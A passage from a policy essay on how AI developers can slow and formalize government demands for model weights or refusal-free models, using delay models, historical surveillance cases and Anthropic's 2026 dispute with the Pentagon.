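- 9:40 am: Boasberg forbids the government to remove the five. Officials take several of them off planes that are still on the ground.
- 10:15 am: their lawyers ask him to protect everyone in the same position.
- 5:00 pm: the hearing opens. At 5:22 Boasberg pauses it so that the government's lawyer can find out whether any removals are under way.
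- About 5:25 and 5:45 pm: two planes take off.
- About 6:45 pm: Boasberg orders the government to bring back anyone on board. A written order follows at 7:25.

The planes flew on, and most of the passengers were in a Salvadoran prison by the next morning.

The same judge issued both orders on the same day, and the government obeyed the one that arrived before takeoff. The evening order came 80 minutes after the first plane left and an hour after the second. If the crews had needed another hour and a half to take off, both planes would still have been on the ground when Boasberg issued it.

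The planes could still have turned round when Boasberg gave the evening order. They landed in El Salvador shortly after midnight, more than five hours later. He found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt, though the government maintains that it complied. A divided appeals panel ended his inquiry in April 2026, and the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026) reports that the full court heard the dispute on September 29 without indicating when it would rule. Whoever is right about contempt, officials found it easy to keep people on the ground and did not turn the planes round. An hour's delay before a step that is hard to reverse, such as copying model weights, is therefore worth much more than an hour afterwards.

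### Putting a number on the delay

In a simple model, courts, legislators and other outside checks respond at an average rate of λ per hour, and a response is equally likely at any moment. The average response time is then 1/λ hours, and the chance that somebody acts during a delay of t hours is 1 − e^(−λt).

If internal controls add a two-hour delay (all figures are illustrative) and outsiders need ten days (240 hours) on average to act, the chance that one of them acts in time is 1 − e^(−2/240), or about 1 percent. If they need three hours on average, the chance is 1 − e^(−2/3), or about 49 percent. If no outsider knows about the demand, the rate at which they act, λ, is zero, and a delay of any length is worth nothing.

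The Texas case suggests a figure between these two. Boasberg issued the morning order about eight and a half hours after the first lawsuit, and the evening order about as long after the wider request. He was dealing with an emergency on a weekend, so most courts would probably be slower.

| Delay (illustrative) | Average response 3 hours | Average response 8.5 hours | Average response 10 days | No outsider told |
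|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15% | 6% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 2 hours | 49% | 21% | 0.8% | 0 |
| 1 day | over 99% | 94% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 week | over 99% | over 99% | 50% | 0 |

A company can gain more by speeding up the response than by slowing down the approval. Suppose it retains outside lawyers, keeps a draft application ready, and tells the lawyers about any demand for the weights as soon as it arrives. If that cuts the average response from ten days to eight and a half hours, the value of a two-hour delay rises from 0.8 percent to 21 percent. With the slower response, the keyholders would have to hold out for 56 hours to reach 21 percent. A secrecy order could restrict whom the company may tell, but the company would keep some of the benefit if it could still reach a judge.

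A court's response can also multiply the delay. Boasberg's orders were to last 14 days. If a two-hour wait brings a 21 percent chance of a 14-day stay, it adds about 70 hours on average, or 35 times the original wait. If judges grant only a third of such applications, it still adds about a day. The hours that keyholders add therefore matter mainly because they give people time to go to court.

The model overstates the value of very short delays because no court acts in the first five minutes. Suppose the lawyers need at least an hour to file, and the response then takes two more hours on average. The average is still three hours, but a two-hour delay is now worth 39 percent instead of 49 percent, and a one-hour delay is worth nothing instead of 28 percent.

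Even if an outsider acts, that may not stop the government. In Yahoo's case the surveillance court ordered the company to comply, and in the Texas case the planes kept flying. If the court has a 50 percent chance of siding with the company, and the government then has a 50 percent chance of obeying, the 49 percent falls to about 12 percent.

### Emergencies

Governments sometimes have good reasons to hurry. *Cooperation or Resistance?* points out that technology companies' handling of data requests affects whether police can prevent terrorist attacks, solve murders and find missing children. Facebook received 32,716 requests from US law enforcement in the first half of 2017, about 180 a day, and provided at least some information for about four fifths of them. A three-day delay on every request would have held up a lot of legitimate police work.

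Demands for model weights, or for a model without refusals, should be far rarer, so a developer can take longer over each one. But some could be urgent. If hackers were shutting down hospitals, for example, a government might want to use a developer's unreleased model to find the flaw they were exploiting, and a two-hour delay could matter.

To avoid some of the delay, developers should let a single duty officer shut a model down or cut off a user, but still require several people to approve copying the weights or removing the model's refusals.

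For urgent demands that need approval, the developer and the government can agree on an emergency procedure in advance. It would name the officials who may invoke it, list what they can get, set a time at which access ends, and require an outside body to review each use within days. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a similar procedure. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance immediately, but must tell a judge of the special court at the time and apply for an order within seven days.

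Later review works tolerably well for surveillance because a judge can order it to stop, but a judge can do little about a copy of the weights that is already outside the developer's control. The emergency procedure should therefore never provide a copy. It should offer use of the model on the developer's own machines, with logging and an expiry time, which is all the hospital example requires.

An emergency procedure can also become the normal one. AT&T's cooperation began in the weeks after a real emergency and continued for years before Congress authorized the programme. An automatic expiry helps only if someone other than the official who declared the emergency must approve an extension.

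### Planning around the delay

A government that knows about a delay can plan for it. In March 2025, officials began gathering detainees near a Texas airport well before the proclamation, and they were loading buses before it was published. Judge Boasberg wrote of an apparent effort to remove people faster than the court proceedings could move. Cole (2026), in *Court orders DC judge to end criminal contempt inquiry into Trump officials*, reports that a former Justice Department lawyer alleged that a senior official had told colleagues the administration intended to ignore court orders. Lederman (2026), in *Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, argues that senior officials plotted to disable judicial review.

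The appeals panel that ended the inquiry disagreed. Cole reports that the two judges in the majority gave weight to the wording of Boasberg's spoken order, which told officials to turn the planes round but did not forbid them to hand the passengers to El Salvador. A hurried order is easier to read narrowly, so a longer delay may make an order clearer as well as more likely.

The *National Law Review* sees similar planning in the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in February 2026. In its reading, the government had learned from the Apple case that litigation was slow and uncertain. The threat to use the Defense Production Act, with a 72-hour deadline, looked like an attempt to avoid going to court.

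An official who learns that a developer's approvals take two hours can serve the order two hours earlier and still meet a deadline. The delay is still useful if outsiders hear of the demand when it arrives, because they also start two hours earlier and have just as long to act. Preparation can also reveal a plan. The five Venezuelans sued before the buses left because they had apparently heard about the proclamation. A planner's best response is secrecy, so a developer that expects officials to plan ahead should put more effort into early notice than into longer waits.

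### When the government has AI

Advanced AI could let a government act faster than courts or parliaments can respond. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that the friction of a large bureaucracy has historically limited what leaders can do, and that AI could remove it. For example, software in Colonel Kim's post might have cleared the helicopters almost immediately. If AI systems replaced officials and soldiers, nobody would be left to refuse an unlawful order or carry it out slowly.

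In the model, the value of a delay depends only on the product of λ and t, so if courts became ten times faster, a delay one tenth as long would be worth the same. If only the government becomes faster, the keyholders still add two hours, but the preparation that might have alerted a lawyer takes less time, and officials can do more with a copied model before anyone reacts.

The developer could make this worse by automating its own approvals. If an AI agent replaced the keyholders and cut the wait from two hours to one minute, the chance that outsiders respond in time would fall from 49 percent to about half a percent, even with outsiders who respond in three hours. Copying weights to an outside party and removing a model's refusals are rare enough that people can keep approving them by hand without slowing much other work.

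Faster oversight would help too. Forethought recommends comprehensive logs of government AI use, automatic alerts to courts or congressional committees, and more use of AI by judges and legislators. It regards judicial review at machine speed as speculative and says it has no great answers on how to do it. Some oversight could be faster without new technology. On March 15, 2025, Boasberg gave his spoken order eight and a half hours after the lawyers' wider request, and almost seven of those hours passed before the hearing opened. The government had asked him to wait until Monday, but a hearing at noon would probably have led to an order before the planes left.

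## What happens when a company demands formal legal process?

A delay helps only after a company receives a demand in a form it expects to obey. Many demands start as a phone call or a meeting, and insisting on a written document can influence whether they go any further.

### From a phone call to a signed demand

Suppose a senior security official phones the chief executive of an AI developer and asks for an unreleased model with its refusals removed. He cites no statute, but she wants to stay on good terms with his agency. If no company rule prevents it, she can agree during the call, and there may be no record of the request except their memories.

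Suppose three of five keyholders must approve anything the company does for a government, and none may approve without a written demand on file that names its legal authority and the official responsible. The chief executive may still want to help, but she can't promise anything and can only tell the official where to send the demand.

The official then has to ask his agency's lawyers for a legal basis. They may find none, or find that only someone more senior may invoke it. He or his superior must sign the demand, which makes a particular person answerable if it later proves unlawful. The signed document can then reach a court, an inspector general or a congressional committee. Each step brings in people who were not on the call and may object. The official can avoid all of this by dropping the demand, and he doesn't have to tell anyone he made it.

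The writing rule and the approval rule are each weak alone. If the chief executive didn't need approval, she could ignore the requirement for a written demand without anyone else knowing. If she needed approval from three colleagues but no document, she could tell them that the government had asked, and they might take her word for it. Under both rules, she can act without a written demand only if all three colleagues overlook its absence.

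The rule also gives the chief executive an excuse for refusing a request. An official might punish a company for refusing him, but a requirement that applies to every agency is harder to take offence at. The excuse works only if the chief executive can't suspend the rule herself, so changing it should require the board's consent and perhaps a few days' notice.

### Why companies insist, and why they stop

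Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) sets out a theory of how technology companies resist government requests for their users' data. In one technique, which he calls proceduralism and litigiousness, companies stop cooperating beyond what the law requires and readily go to court. They also design products that are harder to search, which he calls technological unilateralism, and rally legislators and the public against surveillance.

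Rozenshtein argues that companies have financial and ideological reasons to resist the government, as well as reasons to cooperate. When they resist, they expose the agencies to more checks from Congress, the courts, and other parts of the executive branch, such as the departments responsible for the economy and foreign relations. Earlier scholars had thought that a government could control a few giant companies more easily than many small ones, and that the giants had good reasons to cooperate: patriotism, favour with regulators, and sales to the agencies. All of these reasons apply to AI developers too.

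In his view, companies support democratic control of surveillance when they strengthen these checks, and undermine it when their technical changes stop the government from using its lawful powers. By that standard, requiring a written request is one of the easier forms of resistance to defend, because an official with valid authority still gets what he asked for. Splitting an AI developer's decryption keys among people beyond the reach of any court would be harder to defend.

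*Cooperation or Resistance?* objects that no company resists consistently. Western Union cooperated informally with US intelligence for decades, stopped in the 1970s, and resumed after September 11, 2001. Companies also differ in how they answer similar demands. In 2006, the Justice Department wanted data on the search queries of millions of Google's users to help defend a child-protection law. Google refused the subpoena and eventually had to hand over only some of the records. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied with similar subpoenas without objecting.

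Google's refusal came days before it launched a censored search engine in China, and many commentators suspected that it wanted to improve its reputation for protecting privacy. Users' records stayed private whatever the motive, but the episode suggests that a company may resist only as long as it has reasons to. A written rule is most useful after those reasons have weakened, when a new chief executive would prefer to comply.

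Litigation can also improve the process for other companies. In October 2017, after Microsoft sued it, the US government adopted strict guidelines on when its prosecutors may seek gag orders, which stop a company from telling outsiders about a demand.

### Thirty years of telegrams

The companies involved in Operation SHAMROCK never made the government put its original request into proper legal form. In August 1945, US Army representatives asked the three main commercial telegraph companies for access to foreign governments' messages. Lawyers advised the companies that such interception would be illegal in peacetime, according to a memorandum published by The Black Vault, a private archive. The companies agreed anyway, on the condition that the attorney general personally assure them of protection from lawsuits.

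The arrangement lasted until May 1975. The Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies, said SHAMROCK was probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans. The NSA obtained no warrants for the telegrams, and it estimated that its analysts reviewed about 150,000 a month in the programme's last two or three years.

At first the companies supplied microfilm or paper tape, and analysts sorted it by hand for foreign messages. In the 1960s, RCA Global and ITT World Communications switched to magnetic tape, which the NSA copied and sorted electronically. The agency could then pick out the telegrams of Americans on its watch lists, which named people whose messages other agencies wanted to see.

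The Church Committee heard testimony that the government had led the companies to believe it would use only the traffic of foreign intelligence targets. But the companies had decided at the outset to keep no documents, so they had no written limit to hold the government to. Western Union International kept more control by sorting the traffic itself and handing over only the messages of certain foreign targets and all messages sent to one country.

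An attorney general might well have signed an order in 1945, just after the war. But a written order would have had to describe what it covered, and someone at RCA could have compared that description with the tapes leaving the building. If the order had an expiry date, later attorneys general would also have had to decide whether to renew it.

The end of the NSA's watch lists suggests that some officials would have refused to approve the surveillance if formally asked. The Church Committee found that at least two attorneys general and two defence secretaries had known in general terms that the NSA was monitoring Americans' international communications, and none had stopped it. In September 1973, the NSA's new director, Lew Allen, wrote to the agencies that used the lists, asking their heads to make sure the contents were appropriate. By then, the FBI's list had more than 600 people and organizations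 on it. Two weeks later, Attorney General Elliot Richardson wrote that the activity was legally questionable and told the FBI and the Secret Service to stop requesting the information. The NSA closed the programme that autumn.

Allen's letter was one of several causes. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1972 against warrantless wiretaps of domestic groups, and a criminal case was about to force the government to disclose the lists in court. But the practice continued for more than a year after the ruling and ended only when officials had to defend it in writing.

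### Qwest asks for a court order

Qwest, a telephone company with 15 million customers, refused to give the government its phone records because the government offered no legal process, according to a lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio. In a statement reported by The Washington Times (2006), the lawyer said the government approached Qwest in the autumn of 2001 without a warrant or approval from the special surveillance court. Nacchio concluded that the request broke telecommunications privacy law. CBS News quotes the lawyer as describing a "disinclination on the part of the authorities to use any legal process".

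The Salt Lake Tribune, summarizing the original USA Today report, cites an unnamed source who said that Qwest's lawyers asked the NSA to get the special court's approval, and that the agency declined because the court might not agree. A second source confirmed this. If this is true, the request for legal process served its purpose by stopping a demand that officials doubted they could justify.

The NSA kept asking until Nacchio left in June 2002, and his successor ended the talks in 2004, according to Fox News' *Ex-Qwest CEO Balked at NSA's Request for Records*. Qwest therefore kept refusing for more than two years, under two chief executives.

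This evidence is weaker than it looks because it rests on Nacchio's lawyer and unnamed sources. Nacchio later faced criminal charges and had reason to present himself as a target of government retaliation. The Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged* reports that in court papers he dated the first request earlier, to a meeting on February 27, 2001, months before the attacks. He also claimed that Qwest lost contracts with the NSA and other agencies because it refused, according to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*. If he was right about the contracts, a company can lose significant government business for insisting on legal process, even if the government never issues an order.

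The NSA may also have given up on Qwest easily because it had most of the country's call records from other companies and would lose little without Qwest's. USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had supplied their customers' records. BellSouth denied this and AT&T would not confirm or deny it, according to a news report in court papers published by EFF (2007), a digital-rights group.

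An official who wants a model without refusals could try a rival developer with more accommodating executives. One company's rule that demands be made in writing would then only move the demand elsewhere. This is less of a problem when the official wants the weights of a particular model, because only its developer, and perhaps a cloud provider, can supply them.

### When the paperwork is worthless

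The FBI's misuse of "exigent letters" shows that a written demand can have no legal force. Fine (2010) told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that one FBI unit had issued at least 722 of these letters to three telephone companies between March 2003 and November 2006. The letters requested records on more than 2,000 phone numbers.

Most of the letters cited urgent circumstances and said that the FBI had already asked prosecutors for subpoenas. In most cases the FBI had not asked for them, and many of the requests were not urgent. Nobody with the authority to demand the records had signed the letters, and no FBI lawyer or supervisor had reviewed them. A company that required only a written request would have accepted all 722 letters.

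FBI staff made other requests even more casually, asking by email, by phone, in person and on post-it notes for records on at least 3,500 telephone numbers. Sometimes the companies' employees let agents view records on their screens, a practice known as a "sneak peek". The inspectors could not establish the total number of informal requests because the FBI kept poor records.

These habits developed partly because employees of the telephone companies worked inside the FBI unit from April 2003 to January 2008, an arrangement one senior official compared to "having the ATM in your living room". The employees could search their companies' databases on request, and FBI staff regarded them as part of the team. Some of the employees drafted exigent letters for the FBI to sign.

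AI developers that place engineers inside government agencies run the same risk. An engineer who works beside officials every day will find it awkward to ask them for a signed demand. She should therefore not be able to grant access, and at least some of the keyholders should work outside the agency.

When Fine's office asked FBI staff why they had issued letters they knew to be false, some said they thought someone else had reviewed or approved them. Keyholders could easily make the same mistake. If three of five must approve, each may assume the other two have read the document, and the company gets three approvals for a document nobody has checked. To prevent this, each keyholder should have to record which legal authority the demand names before her approval counts.

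The FBI later tried to provide legal cover for records it already had by issuing 11 "blanket" letters, which used a real legal instrument. The law did not allow this, and none of the letters disclosed that the FBI already had the records. A developer should refuse any demand that promises the paperwork later, because once it has handed over the weights, it has nothing left to withhold if the paperwork never comes.

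The missing formalities also made the demands broader. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the FBI's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010) found that only 77 of the 722 letters, or 11 percent, gave a date range for the records. It concluded that the FBI had obtained substantially more records than it would have through the proper process, including some with no relevance to the investigation. Requiring an official to put his demand in writing can therefore do some good even when he doesn't drop it, because he has to decide what he needs.

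### What the document should contain

Technology companies already have a model for such a rule in the *Implementation Guidelines* of the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology firms, human rights groups, investors and academics. Member companies must require governments to follow established domestic legal process when seeking personal information or restricting expression. They must also *request* a clear written communication that explains the legal basis, names the government body, and includes the name, title and signature of the authorized official.

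A member must require legal process, but it may accept an oral demand in an emergency or where the law permits one, as long as it keeps a record. The exigent letters show that an emergency exception can spread to ordinary cases, so a developer guarding model weights should allow a much narrower exception or none.

To deal with ways around the rule, members need a policy for governments that fail to provide a written directive, including those that make demands through third parties. A sufficiently senior manager must oversee and approve the procedures for handling demands. Members commit not to enter voluntary agreements that would limit users' privacy or expression contrary to the initiative's principles. If a demand looks unlawful or too broad, they should, where appropriate, ask for clarification, seek outside help or go to court, though according to the guidelines no company can challenge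 every demand.

The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* extends this approach to AI companies. It recommends that they decide in advance how to respond when a government provides no written directive, and keep records of government interventions in their services. But the underlying rules concern users' privacy and freedom of expression. They do not directly cover a demand for a copy of the weights, which might not include a request for user data. They also don't require approval from several people, so a single senior manager could satisfy them.

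Enforcement of the Global Network Initiative's principles is fairly weak. Independent assessors review each member company every two years, and the initiative's board decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to improve. *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* explains that the individual assessments are confidential. The public gets a general report with anonymized examples, so an outsider could not tell whether a particular company had handed something over after a phone call.

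A legislature can make the writing requirement stronger than any company policy, because an AI developer's board could abolish its own rule at any meeting. When a US agency uses a "formal written request" to get a customer's bank records, the issuing official must by law sign it and give his name, title, business address and phone number, according to FindLaw. The request must also identify the customer and reasonably describe the records. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 475* reproduces the notice that tells the customer how to contest the request in federal court. A bank's chief executive can't waive these conditions to please an official.

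For model weights, a useful written demand would state:

- the statute or court order that the official relies on, and whether it compels the company or merely asks
- the name, title and signature of an official whom that law authorizes to make the demand
- the exact model version, and whether the government wants a copy, an account or a change to the model's behaviour
- who will use it, for what purpose, and when access ends

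Legal demands often describe technical systems badly, so precision about the model matters. Fang (2024), in *Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries*, drew on 47 interviews with the company staff who process search warrants and the investigators and prosecutors who prepare them. She found that the staff care more about processing warrants quickly than about helping or resisting the government.

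Fang traces much of the trouble to what she calls knowledge misalignment. Investigators don't know how the company stores its data, so they describe what they want in outdated or informal terms. The company's staff, who don't know the case, tend to rely on limits they can measure, such as dates, numbers of accounts or file sizes, to make the task manageable. They sometimes hand over more than the warrant covers and sometimes less. The judges who approve the warrants know no more about the company's systems than the investigators do.

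An order for "the model" could mean the finished weights, every version saved during training, or an account for using the model. A keyholder in a hurry might supply whatever is quickest, which could be a complete copy. She should ask for the demand to be clarified, and read it narrowly if it isn't.

Fang's interviewees were under heavy pressure from the volume of demands. Google and Meta alone received over 230,000 compulsory demands in the United States in 2022. Demands for model weights should be rare enough for lawyers and engineers to go through each one together. But that rarity also means the keyholders may never have handled one, so the company should rehearse with a fictional order.

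### One hundred informal demands

A simple model shows which demands a company is likely to stop by requiring them in writing. Let b be what the demand is worth to the official, c the trouble of making it formal, p the chance that a court or inspector finds it unlawful, and L what he would lose if that happened. He goes ahead if b is greater than c + pL.

Suppose officials make 100 informal demands, with illustrative values of c = 1 and L = 20. Of these demands, 70 are worth 5 to the officials who make them, 20 are worth 10, and the other ten, from the most determined officials, are worth 25. These proportions, also illustrative, are the same whether the legal authority is strong or weak.

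| Legal authority (illustrative) | Informal demands | Chance of an adverse finding | Demand must be worth more than | Demands made formally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 30 | 5% | 2 | 30 |
| Arguable | 50 | 30% | 7 | 15 |
| None | 20 | 90% | 19 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | | | 47 |

The rule stops 53 of the 100 demands, but none with clear legal authority. A fifth of the original demands had no legal authority, compared with only about 4 percent of those that get through. If the chief executive would have agreed to most of the 100 by phone, that is a large improvement for a rule that costs almost nothing to run.

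All ten demands from the most determined officials survive the requirement for formal legal process, and their share of the total rises from 10 percent to 21 percent. Both of the surviving demands that lack legal authority come from these officials. Because the rule filters out officials who are not determined, the company should treat a formal demand with a doubtful legal basis as a sign that someone badly wants what it asks for.

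The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 appears to have begun with a demand by phone. Putting the demand in writing the same day barely slowed officials, but it gave outsiders a document to challenge. Officials can also threaten to use a power before they formally invoke it, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

The result depends heavily on L. If officials expect secrecy, sympathetic judges or a pardon, L might be 4 instead of 20. The three thresholds then fall to 1.2, 2.2 and 4.6. Every demand is worth more than its threshold to the official who makes it, so the company would collect 100 signed documents without stopping any of the demands.

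The FBI's clean-up offers a rough comparison. After the inspectors' first report in 2007, the FBI reviewed the numbers listed in the exigent letters and the 11 blanket letters, and purged the records for nearly 20 percent of them. For hundreds of numbers, it could find no open national security investigation to justify the request, even years later. Proper process would probably have stopped most of those requests, because the agent would have had to document an open investigation.

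The other 80 percent or so might have survived a demand for formal process, but that figure is probably too high because the FBI was judging its own conduct and had years to find a justification. Agents who had to write out their reasons and get a senior signature might also have decided that some numbers were not worth the trouble. The review also missed some of the casual requests, which left too little trace for anyone to list.

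### The demands nobody counts

Demands that officials drop when asked for formal process rarely appear in any statistics. Google and Meta publish how many formal demands they receive, but those counts exclude demands that an official abandons after a phone call. Anyone who used such figures to judge a rule requiring written demands would see only the demands that officials went on to put in writing, most of which the company obeyed, and might conclude that the rule had no effect.

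The cases that become public can make refusals look more common than they are. Qwest's refusal is known because journalists had sources and Nacchio had a lawyer who wanted to tell the story. Companies also advertise their refusals. Google's transparency report presents its resistance to the 2006 subpoena as its first big stand for users' privacy. An executive who quietly agreed to an informal request has no such reason to talk about it, and neither does the official who made it.

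A developer could collect better evidence by logging every informal contact, including calls that produce no result. Each entry would include who called, what they wanted, when the company asked for a written demand, and whether one arrived. The Global Network Initiative already advises members in its guidelines to keep a record of government demands. Where the law allows, a company could also publish yearly totals without naming anyone.

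If the log showed 100 calls and 47 documents, the company would know that 53 demands had gone no further. It wouldn't know how many of those officials had changed their minds and how many had called a competitor instead. To find out, several developers would have to keep the same kind of log and compare them.

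## Does formal process restrain the government or only legitimize its demand?

A company that insists on a signed order assumes that signing carries some risk for the official. But the order may also help the official, because it can protect the company from lawsuits, reassure employees who would have refused the same demand made by phone, and give the next official a precedent. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon tests both possibilities, because the government turned its threats into formal legal acts and two courts reviewed them.

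### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and from March 2025 it had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

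Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 pm that Friday to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

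Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though some would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Neither post cited a statute, but agencies began blocking Claude the same day.

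The paperwork came afterwards. On March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk Anthropic posed, while he was still negotiating with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two different laws on March 3. Anthropic received his letters on March 4, the same day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says that one of the formal determinations did not reach it until March 19. By then it had sued in two courts.

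### Two laws and two rulings

Two laws let the government exclude a supplier whose products might be a route for sabotage: section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hegseth used section 4713 of the second. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, found only one other publicly reported use of either law, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. No court had interpreted either law.

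Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26 against the section 3252 designation and both social media directives. The injunction, a temporary order that lasts while the case continues, did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to change suppliers lawfully. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

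In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The designation also failed under section 3252 itself, because that section concerns an "adversary" who might covertly sabotage or subvert a system, not a supplier that openly insists on a contract term.

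The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2-1 on September 25. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority decided Anthropic does this when it trains restrictions into Claude, and that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law.

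| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Notice before exclusion | The law does not require it | Normally required, but Hegseth declared the matter urgent |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the company had refused a contract term |
| Result | Judge Lin set it aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

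The judges also looked at different facts. Lin found that Anthropic can't see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the two limits on military use existed only in the contract. The majority in Washington emphasized that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Both could be true, because a model that nobody can alter may still refuse things it learned to refuse in training. But Lin asked whether the Pentagon had any real basis for expecting sabotage, while the majority asked only whether its fear of a refusal was reasonable.

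Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Its main argument is that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 18, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). A Supreme Court petition would normally wait for the full court's answer.

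That answer is hard to predict. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive. However, Lotshaw (2026), in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*, reports that the same court has just declined to revisit a panel ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations.

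### What the formal process restrained

The punishment shrank considerably once the government had to defend it under a statute. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have required Amazon and Google, both major Pentagon contractors, to stop dealing with Anthropic. They supply its cloud computing, so Endrias and Rozenshtein warned that the company would lose the computing power it needs to operate. In court, the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized this part of the order. The designation that survived in September covers only Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic can still sell to other agencies and to contractors for their other business.

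Because the government had to give reasons, Anthropic could also test them. Michael told the court on March 17 that the company might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic's staff said under oath that they could not do either. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael wrote only about the risk from future versions of the model. By August, the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than comparable AI models.

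Hegseth's threats also became evidence, although he had made them in a meeting. Anthropic's head of policy was there, and the government did not dispute her account. Lin reasoned that someone who had just considered the company essential to national defence could hardly believe it was a saboteur. Michael's friendly email on March 4 supported the same conclusion.

Formal process restrains impulsive officials more than patient ones. The government's carelessness made Anthropic's case much easier, because Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment, with insults, before anyone had written down a justification. If Hegseth had stayed silent and let his lawyers prepare a record over six weeks, Lin would have had far less evidence of his motive. He might also have avoided some court review, because section 3252 limits lawsuits when the government restricts disclosure of its reasons on national security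 grounds.

Relief from the court was also slow, since Lin's injunction came almost four weeks after the posts. By then, contractors had begun looking for alternatives to Claude, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the dispute.

### What it legitimized

The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon a published opinion in its favour, which it did not have in February. The Pentagon's chief spokesman wrote that the ruling "completely validates" its position. If Hegseth had privately told contractors to avoid Anthropic, they might have obeyed, but he could not have cited two federal judges to support him.

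Lin's decision mainly protects Anthropic, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. But the D.C. Circuit hears challenges under the 2018 act, so its September ruling will govern the next company's case unless a higher authority overturns it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that contractors must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her view that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

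The ruling also weakened the procedure. Section 4713 normally gives a supplier notice and time to reply, but Hegseth skipped both by declaring the matter urgent. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic objects in its petition that the majority excused procedural failings because following the rules would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin had rejected the same excuse under the other law. If courts excuse a missing step because the official was determined to act anyway, that step will rarely restrain the officials who most need it.

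The Pentagon had a serious argument about the risk of depending on Anthropic, but it could have dealt with that risk by buying from someone else, as Amodei had suggested, without calling Anthropic a threat to national security. Thayer (2026), who wrote for a think tank and had filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Endrias and Rozenshtein, who thought the designation unlawful, also accept that such a supplier can be a single point of failure.

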